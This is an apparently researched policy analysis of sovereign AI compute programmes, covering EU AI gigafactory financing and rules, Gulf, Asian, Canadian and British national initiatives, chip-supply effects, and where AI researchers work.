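The EU has set aside €100 million for each medium site and €200 million for each large one, a total of €1 billion. The expansion could add as much as €400 million per medium site and €800 million per large one, or €4 billion altogether, but only if the EU's next long-term budget provides the money. National governments must at least match the EU's contribution in both phases, which brings the public total to €10 billion. ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) reported that the Commission hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors. At the launch, Open Future, in *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), and Stan, in *Europe opens bidding for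 seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (2026), both noted that only about €1 billion was firm.

In 2025, the €20 billion figure included both public and private funding. In 2026, it covers only the private funding, and the number of sites has grown from five to seven after strong interest from EU countries, according to Foo in *EU aims for seven AI gigafactories with €10 billion plan*.

Adding the €10 billion to the €20 billion is questionable, because the public money pays for compute time after a site has opened. It does not help build the site, except by reassuring lenders. Seven sites at €4–5 billion each would cost €28–35 billion. The consortia would have to raise all of it themselves and would receive the public payments later, as income.

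The EU may spend no more on a site's compute time than 17% of what its computing equipment cost. To receive the full €5 billion from the EU, the seven sites would need about €29.4 billion worth of equipment, excluding land, buildings and electricity. Public authorities will therefore spend less than the full €10 billion unless the sites cost well over €30 billion.

### Public money as guaranteed demand

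EuroHPC's 2025 draft plan was to pay grants of up to 35% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and it listed buying compute time only as another option. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that Regulation 2026/150 allows both, but EuroHPC chose purchases alone for the final call. Public authorities promise to buy time at an agreed price for five years, starting once the site passes a technical audit. The consortium must finance construction and operation, but it can show lenders a contract with a reliable customer.

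The Commission and EuroHPC defend this market-led model by arguing that sites costing billions must be able to cover their own costs in the long run. The model also has advantages for taxpayers. If a consortium never finishes its site, the public pays nothing for compute. The consortium also carries most of the risk that the chips become outdated or that customers stay away. When a site expands, the price per unit of performance must not exceed the price in the original bid.

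The drawback is that the public gets only a small part of the capacity, and how much depends on the prices in the bids. At an assumed €2 per hour for one H100-equivalent, the €2 billion for the first phase would buy about 200 million hours a year across all seven sites, slightly less than Jupiter alone can provide. At €3, it would buy less than two-thirds of Jupiter's hours. The public could get even fewer hours because 40–50% of the purchased time is for ready-made services, such as hosted models, which should cost more than plain access to the chips.

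Even at €2 an hour, the public would get only about a tenth of the sites' combined minimum capacity in the first phase. How much the gigafactories contribute to European autonomy therefore depends largely on who rents the rest.

Bidders must show that they have customers, who may come from anywhere. Open Future, a digital policy think tank, doubts that they will be European companies. The firms with enough demand to make a site of this size viable probably include the American cloud companies whose dominance the programme is supposed to reduce. According to Open Future, the Commission's own impact assessment for another law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, found that data-centre operators often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because such contracts bring a faster return.

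EuroHPC requires a consortium that starts with a few large customers to present a timetable for bringing in more European customers. But a site with a long contract from Microsoft has little commercial reason to hurry, and it is unclear how strictly EuroHPC would enforce the timetable.

Open Future also objects that building very large sites steers European AI towards work that needs them, whether or not European companies and researchers turn out to want it. This objection seems weaker, since a large site can also serve many small users. The greater danger is probably that European demand grows slowly and American tenants take the spare capacity.

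### Who may rent the capacity

The rules on sovereignty are stricter for operators than for customers. A European-controlled company must lead each consortium, the site must be in a member state, and qualified staff in the EU must run its critical services. Data from the site's core operations must stay in the EU under European law. Other consortium members can come from a wider range of countries, including any OECD country, so American companies may join.

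Large cloud companies may also rent capacity as anchor customers and run their own services on it. Those services need not meet the sovereignty conditions that apply to the rest of the site, but the site must still screen all end users, including the cloud companies' users. If an access agreement with a foreign entity raises security concerns, a public governance body must approve it in advance. These rules let public authorities exclude unwelcome customers, but they don't require a site to favour European ones.

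The European AI Forum, an association representing more than 3,000 European AI companies, anticipated this in a March 2026 letter to EuroHPC and the Commission. The letter, *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), supported the gigafactories because they could keep European businesses from depending solely on foreign providers. A site that rents most of its chips to those providers would do little to achieve that.

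If public authorities need a large block of chips for a single training run, such as one for a large general-purpose model, the consortium must make its best efforts to provide "a single, undivided allocation", subject to mutual agreement. No rule reserves such a block. A cloud company that books half a site years ahead would probably have firmer rights.

A binding clause would have made a difference only for models well below the frontier. At €2 an hour, first-phase public purchases at one large site would pay for all 40,000 H100-equivalents for about six weeks a year, which is ample for a model like A.X K1. But three months on all of Colossus 2 is about 3.2 billion hours, as much as the public would get from all seven sites in 16 years. A joint laboratory like the one that seven states and the Commission launched in December 2026 could use the gigafactories for experiments, but for a frontier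 run it would have to find compute elsewhere or buy far more gigafactory time.

### Chips and electricity

The chips will be mostly American. Following a trade deal with the United States, the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies for the consortia, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. The letters do not bind the US government, which decides on export licences.

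This dependence is milder than dependence on a rented model. An installed chip keeps working if the United States later stops exports, whereas Anthropic's foreign customers lost Fable 5 at once in June 2026. But the sites will need a second large delivery of chips when they expand, and replacements a few years later, and European alternatives will not be ready in time. EuroHPC expects each site to run European-controlled software by its fourth year of operation, but it only encourages the use of European chips. Koller considers full independence down to the processor unrealistic in the near term.

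Electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States and China, according to a Commission report cited by ABC News. A private investor would notice the difference, but it probably wouldn't determine whether Europe can have large AI sites. A large site running at a constant 150 megawatts uses about 1.3 terawatt-hours a year. At an assumed American price of €50 per megawatt-hour, paying double would add about €66 million a year and paying triple about €131 million. Writing off a €4–5 billion site over five years costs €800 million to €1 billion a year, so the more expensive electricity would add perhaps 7–16% to that.

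Getting a grid connection on time is likely to be harder. In established data-centre hubs such as Frankfurt and Dublin, a large new connection can take many years, but a consortium must open its gigafactory within 18 months of signing the contract. Consortia therefore need sites that already have power or a firm promise of it. A site needs only 15 to 50 megawatts at first, which widens the choice, but must reach 120 or 150 megawatts when the gigafactory expands. EuroHPC scores bids on power capacity but does not make it a condition of entry, so a consortium with an uncertain connection can still compete.

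### Why there will be seven sites

EuroHPC expects the gigafactories to be in at least seven member states. A single site with the programme's combined final minimum of 600,000 H100-equivalents would still be well short of Colossus 2, but it would have six times the minimum for a large gigafactory and be much more useful for training.

The financing rules make such a site almost impossible. A government's commitment covers only a gigafactory on its own territory. France, for instance, has promised €100 million for a project "on French soil". If EuroHPC selects no site in a country, its government keeps the money, though it may choose to buy computing time at a site elsewhere. Ten countries are competing for seven sites, so most of them can expect to get one.

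Even a single gigafactory can be split between countries. A consortium with 75,000 H100-equivalents in one country and 50,000 in another qualifies as a large site. If only one of the two locations reaches full size, the EU divides its purchases between them in proportion to the chips each has.

There are good reasons to spread the sites. It is easier to find 150 megawatts in seven places than a gigawatt in one, and a fault or political dispute at one site would not stop the others. Dispersed sites also suit inference, which will be most of what hospitals, ministries and small companies need. Without a site at home, many governments would probably contribute nothing. But the programme is also officially meant to train frontier models, and spreading the sites to win governments' agreement makes that much harder.

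### IPCEI-AI

In September 2026, 19 states took another step towards IPCEI-AI. An Important Project of Common European Interest (IPCEI) lets several EU countries give a cross-border industrial project subsidies that state-aid rules might otherwise forbid. The Commission has to approve the subsidies, and each government normally funds the companies it has chosen itself.

The plans allow for both frontier training and industrial use. The *IPCEI AI Value-Chain Description* (2025), an early draft by the participating states, includes a "sovereign foundation model", a general model that others can adapt, and separate models for particular industrial sectors. It also covers data processing, deployment and an open AI platform. The stated rationale is growth and competitiveness, so industrial use is likely to get most of the money. A general model could still receive support, but a frontier model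 would require many governments to subsidise the same training run, possibly in another country and by another country's company.

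## National programmes outside the EU and who uses their chips

American companies may end up renting much of Europe's gigafactory capacity. In Abu Dhabi, an American developer was the intended tenant from the start, yet OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* described the project as part of an initiative to help governments "build sovereign AI capability". Whether that description is accurate depends on what counts as national compute.

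### Four meanings of national compute

When a government talks about national compute, it can mean chips located in the country, owned by the state or a local company, governed by national law, or used by domestic developers. Chips in the country raise its share of compute and bring construction work. A state or local owner collects rent and can look for another customer when a contract ends. Legal control helps a ministry keep its files away from foreign courts. But only use by domestic developers takes frontier capacity away from the leading developers, because a chip that is training a Korean model can't train an American one at the same time.

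A ministry that uses local chips to run an open-weight model for public services also keeps those chips from the leading developers, although it doesn't create a rival to those developers. If it runs ChatGPT on the same chips, they support OpenAI's business.

The four meanings can point to different countries for a single machine. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) describes a February 2026 agreement between G42, an Emirati AI company with close ties to the state, the American chipmaker Cerebras and an Abu Dhabi university to set up a large supercomputer in India. The money is Emirati and the chips are American, but the machine will stand in India, follow Indian rules on data and support India's national AI programme. If Indian developers get most of the computing time, India will have what matters most for reducing concentration, even though it will not own the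 machine.

Many governments instead buy a "sovereign" cloud region from Microsoft, Amazon, Google or Oracle. Nandlall, in *Sovereign AI strategies are converging on bottleneck blueprints*, argues that such deals can improve a state's legal authority over its data but leave the profits and the decisions about future supply with the American company. Nandlall considers this a rational choice for a small state, and it probably is, but it does not reduce the concentration of computing power among the leaders.

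### The United Arab Emirates

In May 2025 the Emirati and American presidents attended the unveiling of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). One gigawatt of the campus is Stargate UAE. The Decoder reported that G42 pays for this part and that OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user.

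Epoch estimates that no chips were running there on 18 November 2026. On 8 December G42's data-centre developer, Khazna, announced that it had finished the first two buildings (Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*). They are now entering commissioning, the tests before a site goes into service, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The two buildings are meant to provide 200 megawatts, enough for about 253,000 H100-equivalents at a cost of $7.6 billion. Epoch projects that the full gigawatt will support about 2 million H100-equivalents, cost $37.9 billion and open around January 2028. That computing power would exceed what Colossus 2 has today and be more than three times the final minimum for all seven European gigafactories combined. The dates are rough because Epoch's latest satellite image of the site is a year old.

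Stargate UAE will therefore raise the UAE's share of compute when it is counted by country, and OpenAI's share when it is counted by user. In July 2026 the US Commerce Department eased its export rules for the UAE. It still requires licences for advanced chips going there, but exempts government agencies, certain American AI companies and two Emirati ones, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The exemption for agencies does not cover state-owned companies. The rule is narrower than Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) suggests in describing near-unfettered access for the Emirati government and G42. The two Emirati companies must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their status, so even Emirati ownership of the chips may not last.

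Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues report in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that G42 is among the companies that can now buy chips without US government approval for each purchase. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become an American company with mostly American investors. If they keep that promise, one American company will own the chips at Stargate UAE and another will use them.

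Before the July rule, American officials had considerable influence over chips in the UAE. In November 2025 they approved the export of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN, enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. They attached security and reporting conditions, and reportedly waited until the UAE had fulfilled investment pledges. Just Security reports that only a "first batch" had reached G42 by July. The licences also limited Chinese customers' remote access to the chips. Those limits no longer apply to exempt buyers, so the new rule gives the UAE more say over who uses its chips and gives American critics more reason to want the rule reversed.

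The war with Iran may change the campus more than export rules do. Iranian strikes have damaged Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, and Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that in September the UAE was redrawing the single campus as a network of smaller sites, some of them underground. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan. Spreading out the chips would protect them but make the largest cluster smaller, so OpenAI would probably use the sites more for inference and less for training.

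Cost is another problem. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States. Just Security's analysts assumed that the war would add six months to construction, 10% to building costs excluding computing equipment, and an annual insurance premium of 0.5% of the investment. On those assumptions, returns in the UAE fall below those in the United States. OpenAI has pulled back from other Stargate sites abroad, although it told Fattah and colleagues that it was making good progress in the UAE.

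### Saudi Arabia

The gap between pledges and money is much larger at HUMAIN, the AI company of Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Its chief executive has spoken of 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and 6.6 gigawatts by 2034, at a cost of about $77 billion (EnterpriseAM). Under a later plan with Nvidia, HUMAIN would deploy up to 600,000 chips within three years, some of them in the United States (Middle East AI News, *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*). The chips in the United States would not raise Saudi Arabia's share of compute.

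The firm commitments are far smaller. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that HUMAIN agreed in November 2026 to borrow up to $667 million from a state infrastructure fund, less than 1% of the $77 billion. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), up to $293 million of this is for chips drawing about 25 megawatts, and up to $373 million is for grid connections that could supply a gigawatt. Building the grid first is reasonable, because power lines keep their value much longer than chips do, but it means that over half the money buys no compute. HUMAIN hopes to raise another $2.5 billion from investors, according to Fattah and colleagues.

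Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that HUMAIN received its first Blackwells in December 2025 and that its AMD chips went live in September 2026, with up to 250 megawatts more to follow from 2027. The Saudi Ministry of Commerce uses HUMAIN's machines for inspections and fraud detection, and the company says its current cluster is more than 90% utilised, according to Middle East AI News. High utilisation is a good sign of demand, but it does not measure how much of that demand comes from Saudi developers.

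In October HUMAIN announced plans for another 84 megawatts of capacity, which the company estimates is about 27,000 Nvidia GPUs (EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA*, 2026). Of that capacity, 50 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). If the chips are spread evenly across the capacity, that customer gets about 16,000 of them, leaving about 11,000 for everyone else. Amazon and HUMAIN plan to offer up to 50 megawatts in a separate Saudi zone by 2028 (Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December*, 2026).

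### South Korea, Japan and India

South Korea comes closest to passing the test of domestic use. Its government pledged to secure 10,000 GPUs within a year for a national computing centre, and the wider public-private programme covers more than a quarter of a million, according to Nandlall. Nvidia announced in October 2025 that up to 50,000 of these would go to the government's own programme. Most of the rest were for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and the internet company Naver. If all of them are Blackwell chips, a quarter of a million would be over 600,000 H100-equivalents, about as much as the seven European gigafactories must eventually have. But these figures are for orders and plans, and far fewer chips have been installed.

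The buyers are mostly Korean companies that will use the chips themselves, for factories and robots as well as language models. SK Telecom bought the Nvidia chips on which it trained A.X K1. Nandlall credits South Korea with understanding that direct purchases can keep up with new generations of chips, whereas grant programmes follow the slower timetable of public budgets. The European gigafactories support that argument, since their planned opening comes almost three and a half years after the pledge.

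Since 2024, Japan's economy ministry has used its GENIAC programme to subsidise compute for domestic model developers, who must reach agreed milestones. GENIAC owns no chips. The developers rent them from commercial clouds, including Amazon's, so Japanese developers get the capacity even when an American company owns the chips. This does more to dilute the leading developers' share of compute than a Japanese-owned data centre with an American tenant would, but it gives Japan less autonomy, since Japan can't keep the chips running if the supplier withdraws. Japan subsidises domestic cloud companies separately.

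The IndiaAI Mission combines the two approaches. In 2024, the government approved about ₹104 billion (roughly $1.25 billion) over five years for compute, models, data and training. Private companies own the GPUs, and the state subsidises their rental to Indian start-ups and researchers. Joshi reports that the pool had 38,000 GPUs in early 2026, all from American suppliers. Even if each one matched an H100, which is a generous assumption for a mixed pool, together they would have less than 3% of Colossus 2's computing power. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 11 sovereign AI projects in India, more than in any other country, though many projects can share a modest amount of compute.

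### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada's 2024 budget promised C$2 billion over five years for private data centres, public supercomputers and subsidised computing access for smaller companies. The 2025 budget added about C$926 million for public infrastructure. An early grant of up to C$240 million went to Cohere, a Toronto developer, which chose the American company CoreWeave to build and run its data centre. The government is therefore paying for domestic use of machines that a foreign company operates, much as Japan does. This design also makes Canada depend heavily on Cohere, and the country would lose the main result of the grant if the company moved abroad or sold itself to an American buyer.

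In Britain the AI Research Resource gives researchers and start-ups time on public machines. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost about £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips. In 2025 the government promised another £1 billion and a twentyfold expansion of the resource by 2030. By comparison, the world's compute would grow about 120-fold in five years if it kept growing 2.6-fold a year. A separate Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million to support British AI companies.

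The British government also designates AI Growth Zones, where data centres get faster planning decisions and priority for grid connections. According to Nandlall, the government's own assessment is that the grid is the biggest obstacle. The zones can attract far more compute than the state could buy. But they mainly affect where chips are located, and the tenants may well be the American companies that already dominate.

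### The programmes compared

The table gives the latest dated figure for each programme. Sums at different stages are not comparable with one another.

| Programme | Money pledged, committed or spent | Accelerators | Main users | Foreign conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE: Stargate UAE | Projected cost $37.9bn for 1 GW, including $7.6bn for the first 200 MW | None running (18 November 2026) | OpenAI | Licence-free only for approved buyers; two Emirati companies must become American or reapply by April 2027 |
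| Saudi Arabia: HUMAIN | About $77bn pledged to 2034; loans of up to $667m agreed (November 2026) | Up to 35,000 licensed (November 2025); about 27,000 in a new plan (October 2026) | Ministries, Saudi companies, American customers | US export licences with security and reporting terms |
| South Korea: GPU purchases | 1.46 trillion won budgeted for state purchases (2025) | Over 250,000 planned, up to 50,000 of them for the state (2025) | Korean companies and developers | US licence rule not enforced |
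| Japan: GENIAC | Subsidies tied to milestones, since 2024 | None of its own | Japanese model developers | US licence rule not enforced; terms of the cloud companies |
| India: IndiaAI Mission | About ₹104bn approved for five years (2024) | 38,000 (early 2026) | Indian start-ups and researchers | US licence rule not enforced |
| Canada: compute strategy | C$2bn pledged (2024), about C$926m added (2025); up to C$240m granted to Cohere (2024) | – | Cohere, researchers, smaller companies | US licence rule not enforced |
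| UK: AI Research Resource and Sovereign AI Unit | About £225m spent on Isambard-AI; £1bn more pledged for the resource and up to £500m for the unit (2025) | 5,448 in Isambard-AI (2025) | Researchers, start-ups | US licence rule not enforced |

Countries with the entry "not enforced" could lose their free access to the most advanced AI chips. American regulations formally require a licence to export these chips to any country, but the Commerce Department enforces this only for certain groups of countries and for companies with headquarters in some of them, as the Federal Register notice explains. Allies such as Japan and Canada are outside those groups, so they can buy freely. Their access depends on an enforcement policy set out in guidance, which officials could presumably change almost as fast as they cut off Fable 5 in June 2026.

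### Foreign partners in the CNAS index

American involvement is common well beyond these seven countries. More than three-fifths of the projects that CNAS tracks have at least one disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those, or about half of all the projects, involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45% of infrastructure projects. According to CNAS, a government that builds a data centre to avoid relying on American cloud providers mostly shifts its dependence to another layer of American technology.

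The dependence may be weakening. Projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% in April 2026 to 37% in the August update, and they make up about half of all those added since January. Nvidia's share also fell, from 52% in an earlier CNAS count that Joshi cites. This may not be the beginning of real independence, but some governments are certainly trying harder to use local companies.

Two entries in the index show why the trend is weak evidence. CNAS lists only Korean partners for A.X K1, although it uses Nvidia chips. For 1HealthAI, the Spanish health supercomputer, it lists only Spanish and EU partners and no accelerators, since the machine is still in development. A project can therefore count as free of foreign partners because it bought its chips without a partnership or because it has not chosen them yet. New projects are especially likely not to have chosen their chips.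 CNAS finds it hard to imagine a sovereign compute project outside China wholly independent of American technology in the near term.

Buying chips from Nvidia does not in itself help OpenAI or Anthropic, which compete for the same chips, but buying from the large cloud companies can help them indirectly. For example, Abu Dhabi's government cloud brings revenue to Oracle, which also provides OpenAI's site in Abilene.

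### Investing in the leading developers

Some governments strengthen the leading AI companies more directly, by financing them. Fattah and colleagues report that state-backed Gulf funds are significant investors in OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Abu Dhabi's MGX raised $49 billion for AI deals in July 2026. In November, Gulf funds were reportedly discussing whether to join an OpenAI financing round of $20–30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). The Stargate UAE agreement also included Emirati investment in Stargate sites in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says it will expand Stargate AI infrastructure project to the UAE*.

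At Epoch's projected cost for Stargate UAE, $1 billion buys about 53,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice what Jupiter has. A Gulf fund that invests a few billion dollars in an American developer could therefore give that developer more compute than most sovereign programmes have bought for their own countries.

These investments make sense for the Gulf states. Joshi describes them as a kind of geopolitical insurance, because an American administration has reasons to look after a country that hosts American machines and finances American companies. The July export rule suggests that this insurance works. Investors also share in the profits if the leaders stay ahead. But the UAE secures its own access by making the leaders stronger, and other middle powers gain nothing from this. Gulf money can also help developers in other countries. MGX has recently increased its investment in a data centre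 near Paris whose main user is Mistral, the French developer.

### Do sovereign orders displace the leaders' chips or add to production?

If a Korean company buys 10,000 GPUs, the result in the short run is closer to the leading developers getting 10,000 fewer than to Nvidia making 10,000 more, because chipmakers cannot quickly expand any of the main stages of production.

In its May 2026 study of the shortage, CNAS considers two components especially scarce. The first is the logic wafer, the silicon disc from which manufacturers cut the processors. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Its production lines for the current generation have run at or near full capacity since late 2025, and new plants take two to four years to build. Customers booked the whole output of a planned plant in Arizona before construction had begun.

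Memory is just as scarce. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, in which memory chips are stacked so that data can move faster. This type takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Only Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron produce memory on a large scale, and the head of SK Hynix has warned that the shortage could last until 2030.

Packaging, which joins the processor and memory into one unit, was the main limit on chip production in 2023. The shortage has since eased, but a lack of packaging capacity reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast for Google's 2026 production from four million chips to three million.

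In March 2026, when uncertainty over American rules held up sales of its H200 to China, Nvidia moved the chip's production slots at TSMC to a newer chip that OpenAI, Google and other American companies had ordered. A sovereign order should similarly take capacity from other buyers, though not necessarily from the leading developers, which have long contracts and can pay more than almost anyone. Universities, small cloud companies and poorer governments have neither advantage, so a wealthy middle power may mostly displace them.

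A simple calculation brings these effects together. Suppose a programme buys x chips. Domestic users get a fraction u of them, and leading developers rent the rest. A fraction e of the order leads to extra production, and the remainder displaces other buyers. Of the displaced chips, a fraction d would have gone to the leading developers. Their compute then changes by

x[(1 − u) − (1 − e)d]

The first term is what they gain as tenants, and the second is what they lose as rival buyers. Since the leading developers probably use less than half of the world's compute, a d of one half is a reasonable upper guess if all buyers lose in proportion. For an order of 100,000 chips, that gives these results:

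| Who uses the chips | Supply fixed (e = 0) | Supply expands fully (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic users only | −50,000 | 0 |
| 60% leading developers, 40% domestic users | +10,000 | +60,000 |
| Leading developers only | +50,000 | +100,000 |

If the unnamed American customer is a leading developer, the middle row matches HUMAIN's 84-megawatt expansion, which would leave the leaders slightly better off even in a severe chip shortage. The bottom row probably overstates the effect of Stargate UAE while chips are scarce, because OpenAI might otherwise have rented the same chips in Texas. In that case, the project would have changed only the chips' location, d would equal 1, and OpenAI's net gain would be zero.

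Hosting American companies' data centres helps the leading AI developers more when electricity is scarce, as it was in 2024 and 2025. CNAS points out that most American chip exports go to data centres that American companies build abroad. Without those sites, a shortage of data centres with power could again become the main limit on the companies' growth. A Gulf state that offers land and a gigawatt of power therefore eases a constraint on the leading developers, whereas a Korean purchase for domestic use leaves fewer chips for them.

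Supply can expand over several years, and steady orders help persuade chipmakers to invest. TSMC and the memory companies spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, partly because they had overbuilt after the pandemic, when customers placed double orders. TSMC's chief executive has admitted to being "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real, and the company reserves capacity for buyers with a long record of reliable demand. A government with a budget and a signed contract could in time become such a buyer, but chipmakers have another reason for caution when a government announces 600,000 chips and finances a few thousand.

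Sovereign orders probably have little effect on total production for now, since the whole industry spends close to $1 trillion a year. Where these orders lead to new plants, the leading developers can buy from those plants too.

Whether orders displace other buyers' chips or add to world supply makes little difference to the leaders' share of compute, unless contracts protect the leaders from losing chips. Suppose they have half of a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, and a middle power obtains 500,000 for its own developers. If supply is fixed and everyone else loses in proportion, the leaders fall to 9.75 million out of 20 million. If the 500,000 are extra, the leaders keep 10 million out of 20.5 million. Their share is about 48.8% in both cases. If supply is fixed but contracts protect the leaders from any loss, they still have half, and the middle power's chips come entirely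 from others outside the frontier.

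## Why AI researchers cluster and whether public programmes move them

AI researchers are much less concentrated by country than AI chips. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI institute, counts about 220,500 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States, 50,500 in India, 48,500 in Germany, 34,400 in the United Kingdom and 31,500 in Canada. The United States has 42% of the total for the 21 countries listed, which exclude China. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimates give the country about 80% of the computing power outside China.

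Middle powers therefore have many people who work on AI but far fewer who have trained a frontier model, and most public recruitment schemes do little to attract people with that experience.

### Where researchers train and work

The longest record comes from NeurIPS, the largest academic AI conference. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, traced the careers of authors at the 2019 and 2022 conferences. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the results. The Economist applied the same method to a random sample of 600 papers from 2025.

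| Where NeurIPS authors worked | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| China | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| All other countries | 30% | 30% | 31% |

China's share rose by almost exactly as much as the United States' share fell. The combined share of all other countries hardly changed in six years, although Canada, Britain and several European states were paying to attract AI researchers. The table probably overstates the American decline, because Chinese academics need conference papers for promotion, while many of the best researchers in the United States work for companies that publish little.

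Half of the 2025 authors took their first degree in China and only 12% in the United States. Chinese graduates also leave less often than they used to. The share of authors with a Chinese first degree who worked in China rose from about a third in 2019 to 68% in 2025.

The United States still gains more AI researchers than it loses, but the gain has shrunk. Stanford HAI reports that the number moving there has fallen 89% since 2017, but its chart shows arrivals minus departures, so some of the fall may come from people leaving. The figures are twelve-month rolling averages. If they are averages of monthly counts, the United States had a net gain of about 310 researchers in 2025, Britain 60, Saudi Arabia 40, the United Arab Emirates 30 and France one, while South Korea had a net loss of about 20, Germany 30, Canada 85 and India 200.

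Even the largest of these numbers is tiny compared with the number of researchers already in each country. As the United States has become less attractive, researchers have so far mostly stayed where they are. BCG's *Top Talent Tracker* (2026), which covers people with doctorates in all fields, similarly found that researcher migration fell 19% in a year. Among those who did move, English-speaking countries lost ground to continental Europe.

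### The people who have trained frontier models

Highly cited academics and the people who train frontier models are mostly different groups. Citations build up over decades, and *Voices of Innovation*, a study by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, found that most of the leading AI researchers in the United States were late in their careers or retired. About 74% had held university posts while publishing their work of the past decade. Universities now rarely train large models. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025, companies alone produced 87 and universities alone one.

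A frontier training run needs people who can keep tens of thousands of accelerators working together, choose the mix of data, and notice early when a run is going wrong. They learn these skills mainly by doing the work. Nobody publishes a count of them, but The Economist found 483 contributors credited on OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing, design and leadership staff. A leading developer may therefore have a few hundred people with this experience, and there are perhaps a few thousand worldwide. Many of them publish too little to appear in any citation ranking.

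A country can also train its own AI researchers. None of the core contributors to R1, the DeepSeek model that startled American developers in January 2025, had a degree from outside China. They learned on the job at a company with enough chips for them to practise on. In Europe, that opportunity is harder to provide than a good doctoral programme.

### What a leading laboratory offers

Pay is the most visible attraction. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Such offers are rare, but ordinary researchers at these companies still earn several times a professor's salary. BCG calls private American pay unmatchable but says academic salaries differ much less between countries. Governments can therefore compete for professors, but rarely for the people who run training at OpenAI.

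Compute matters nearly as much to many researchers, because it determines how many ideas they can test. A researcher who can start a large experiment the same day learns more in a year than one who applies for machine time and waits two months for a decision.

Colleagues matter because no one person knows how to do every part of building a frontier model. According to Abecassis et al., Meta seems to have struggled to reach the frontier, despite abundant compute and data, partly because it lacked a critical mass of leading researchers. If they are right, a public laboratory with ample compute but only a handful of experienced researchers would have the same difficulty.

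Much of what those colleagues know is unpublished. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their training datasets or how long training took. Failed experiments are even harder to learn about from outside. A newcomer to a leading laboratory hears within weeks about failed approaches that an outsider may use a year's compute to rule out.

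Visa rules limit which foreign researchers can accept a job offer. In September 2025 the US government put a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas for skilled foreign workers. A leading developer can easily pay that, but a university or small start-up usually can't, so the fee may have strengthened the largest employers' position. Restrictions on students do more damage to the American cluster in the long run, because most of its foreign researchers first came to study. The June 2026 export directive added another worry by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's two newest models.

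These attractions reinforce one another. Experienced people build better models, which bring in revenue and investment. That money pays for more compute and higher salaries, which attract more experienced people. The unpublished knowledge also grows with every training run. A public programme that matches only one of these attractions will therefore get a poor return. High salaries don't keep researchers who have to queue for chips, and a team that has never run a large cluster can make only limited use of the chips it gets. The programme has to offer all the attractions in one place, which is difficult for a group of governments that each want a site.

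The most senior researchers often move from one leading developer to another. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and in the same week John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure model AlphaFold, left for Anthropic (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). Ordinary AI workers show a similar pattern. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) found that, in 2022 job changes, AI workers in the United States moved into technology companies more often than other workers did, whichever sector they came from. In Europe, the companies at the centre of the network of job moves came from a wider range of industries.

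### Compute per researcher

The joint laboratory that seven European states launched in December 2026 is to have 100 million GPU-hours a year, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026). That is equivalent to about 11,400 GPUs running continuously. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or roughly 3,500 for each of the 483 people credited on GPT-5. If the European chips are similar to H100s, the laboratory could provide that much computing power to about three researchers.

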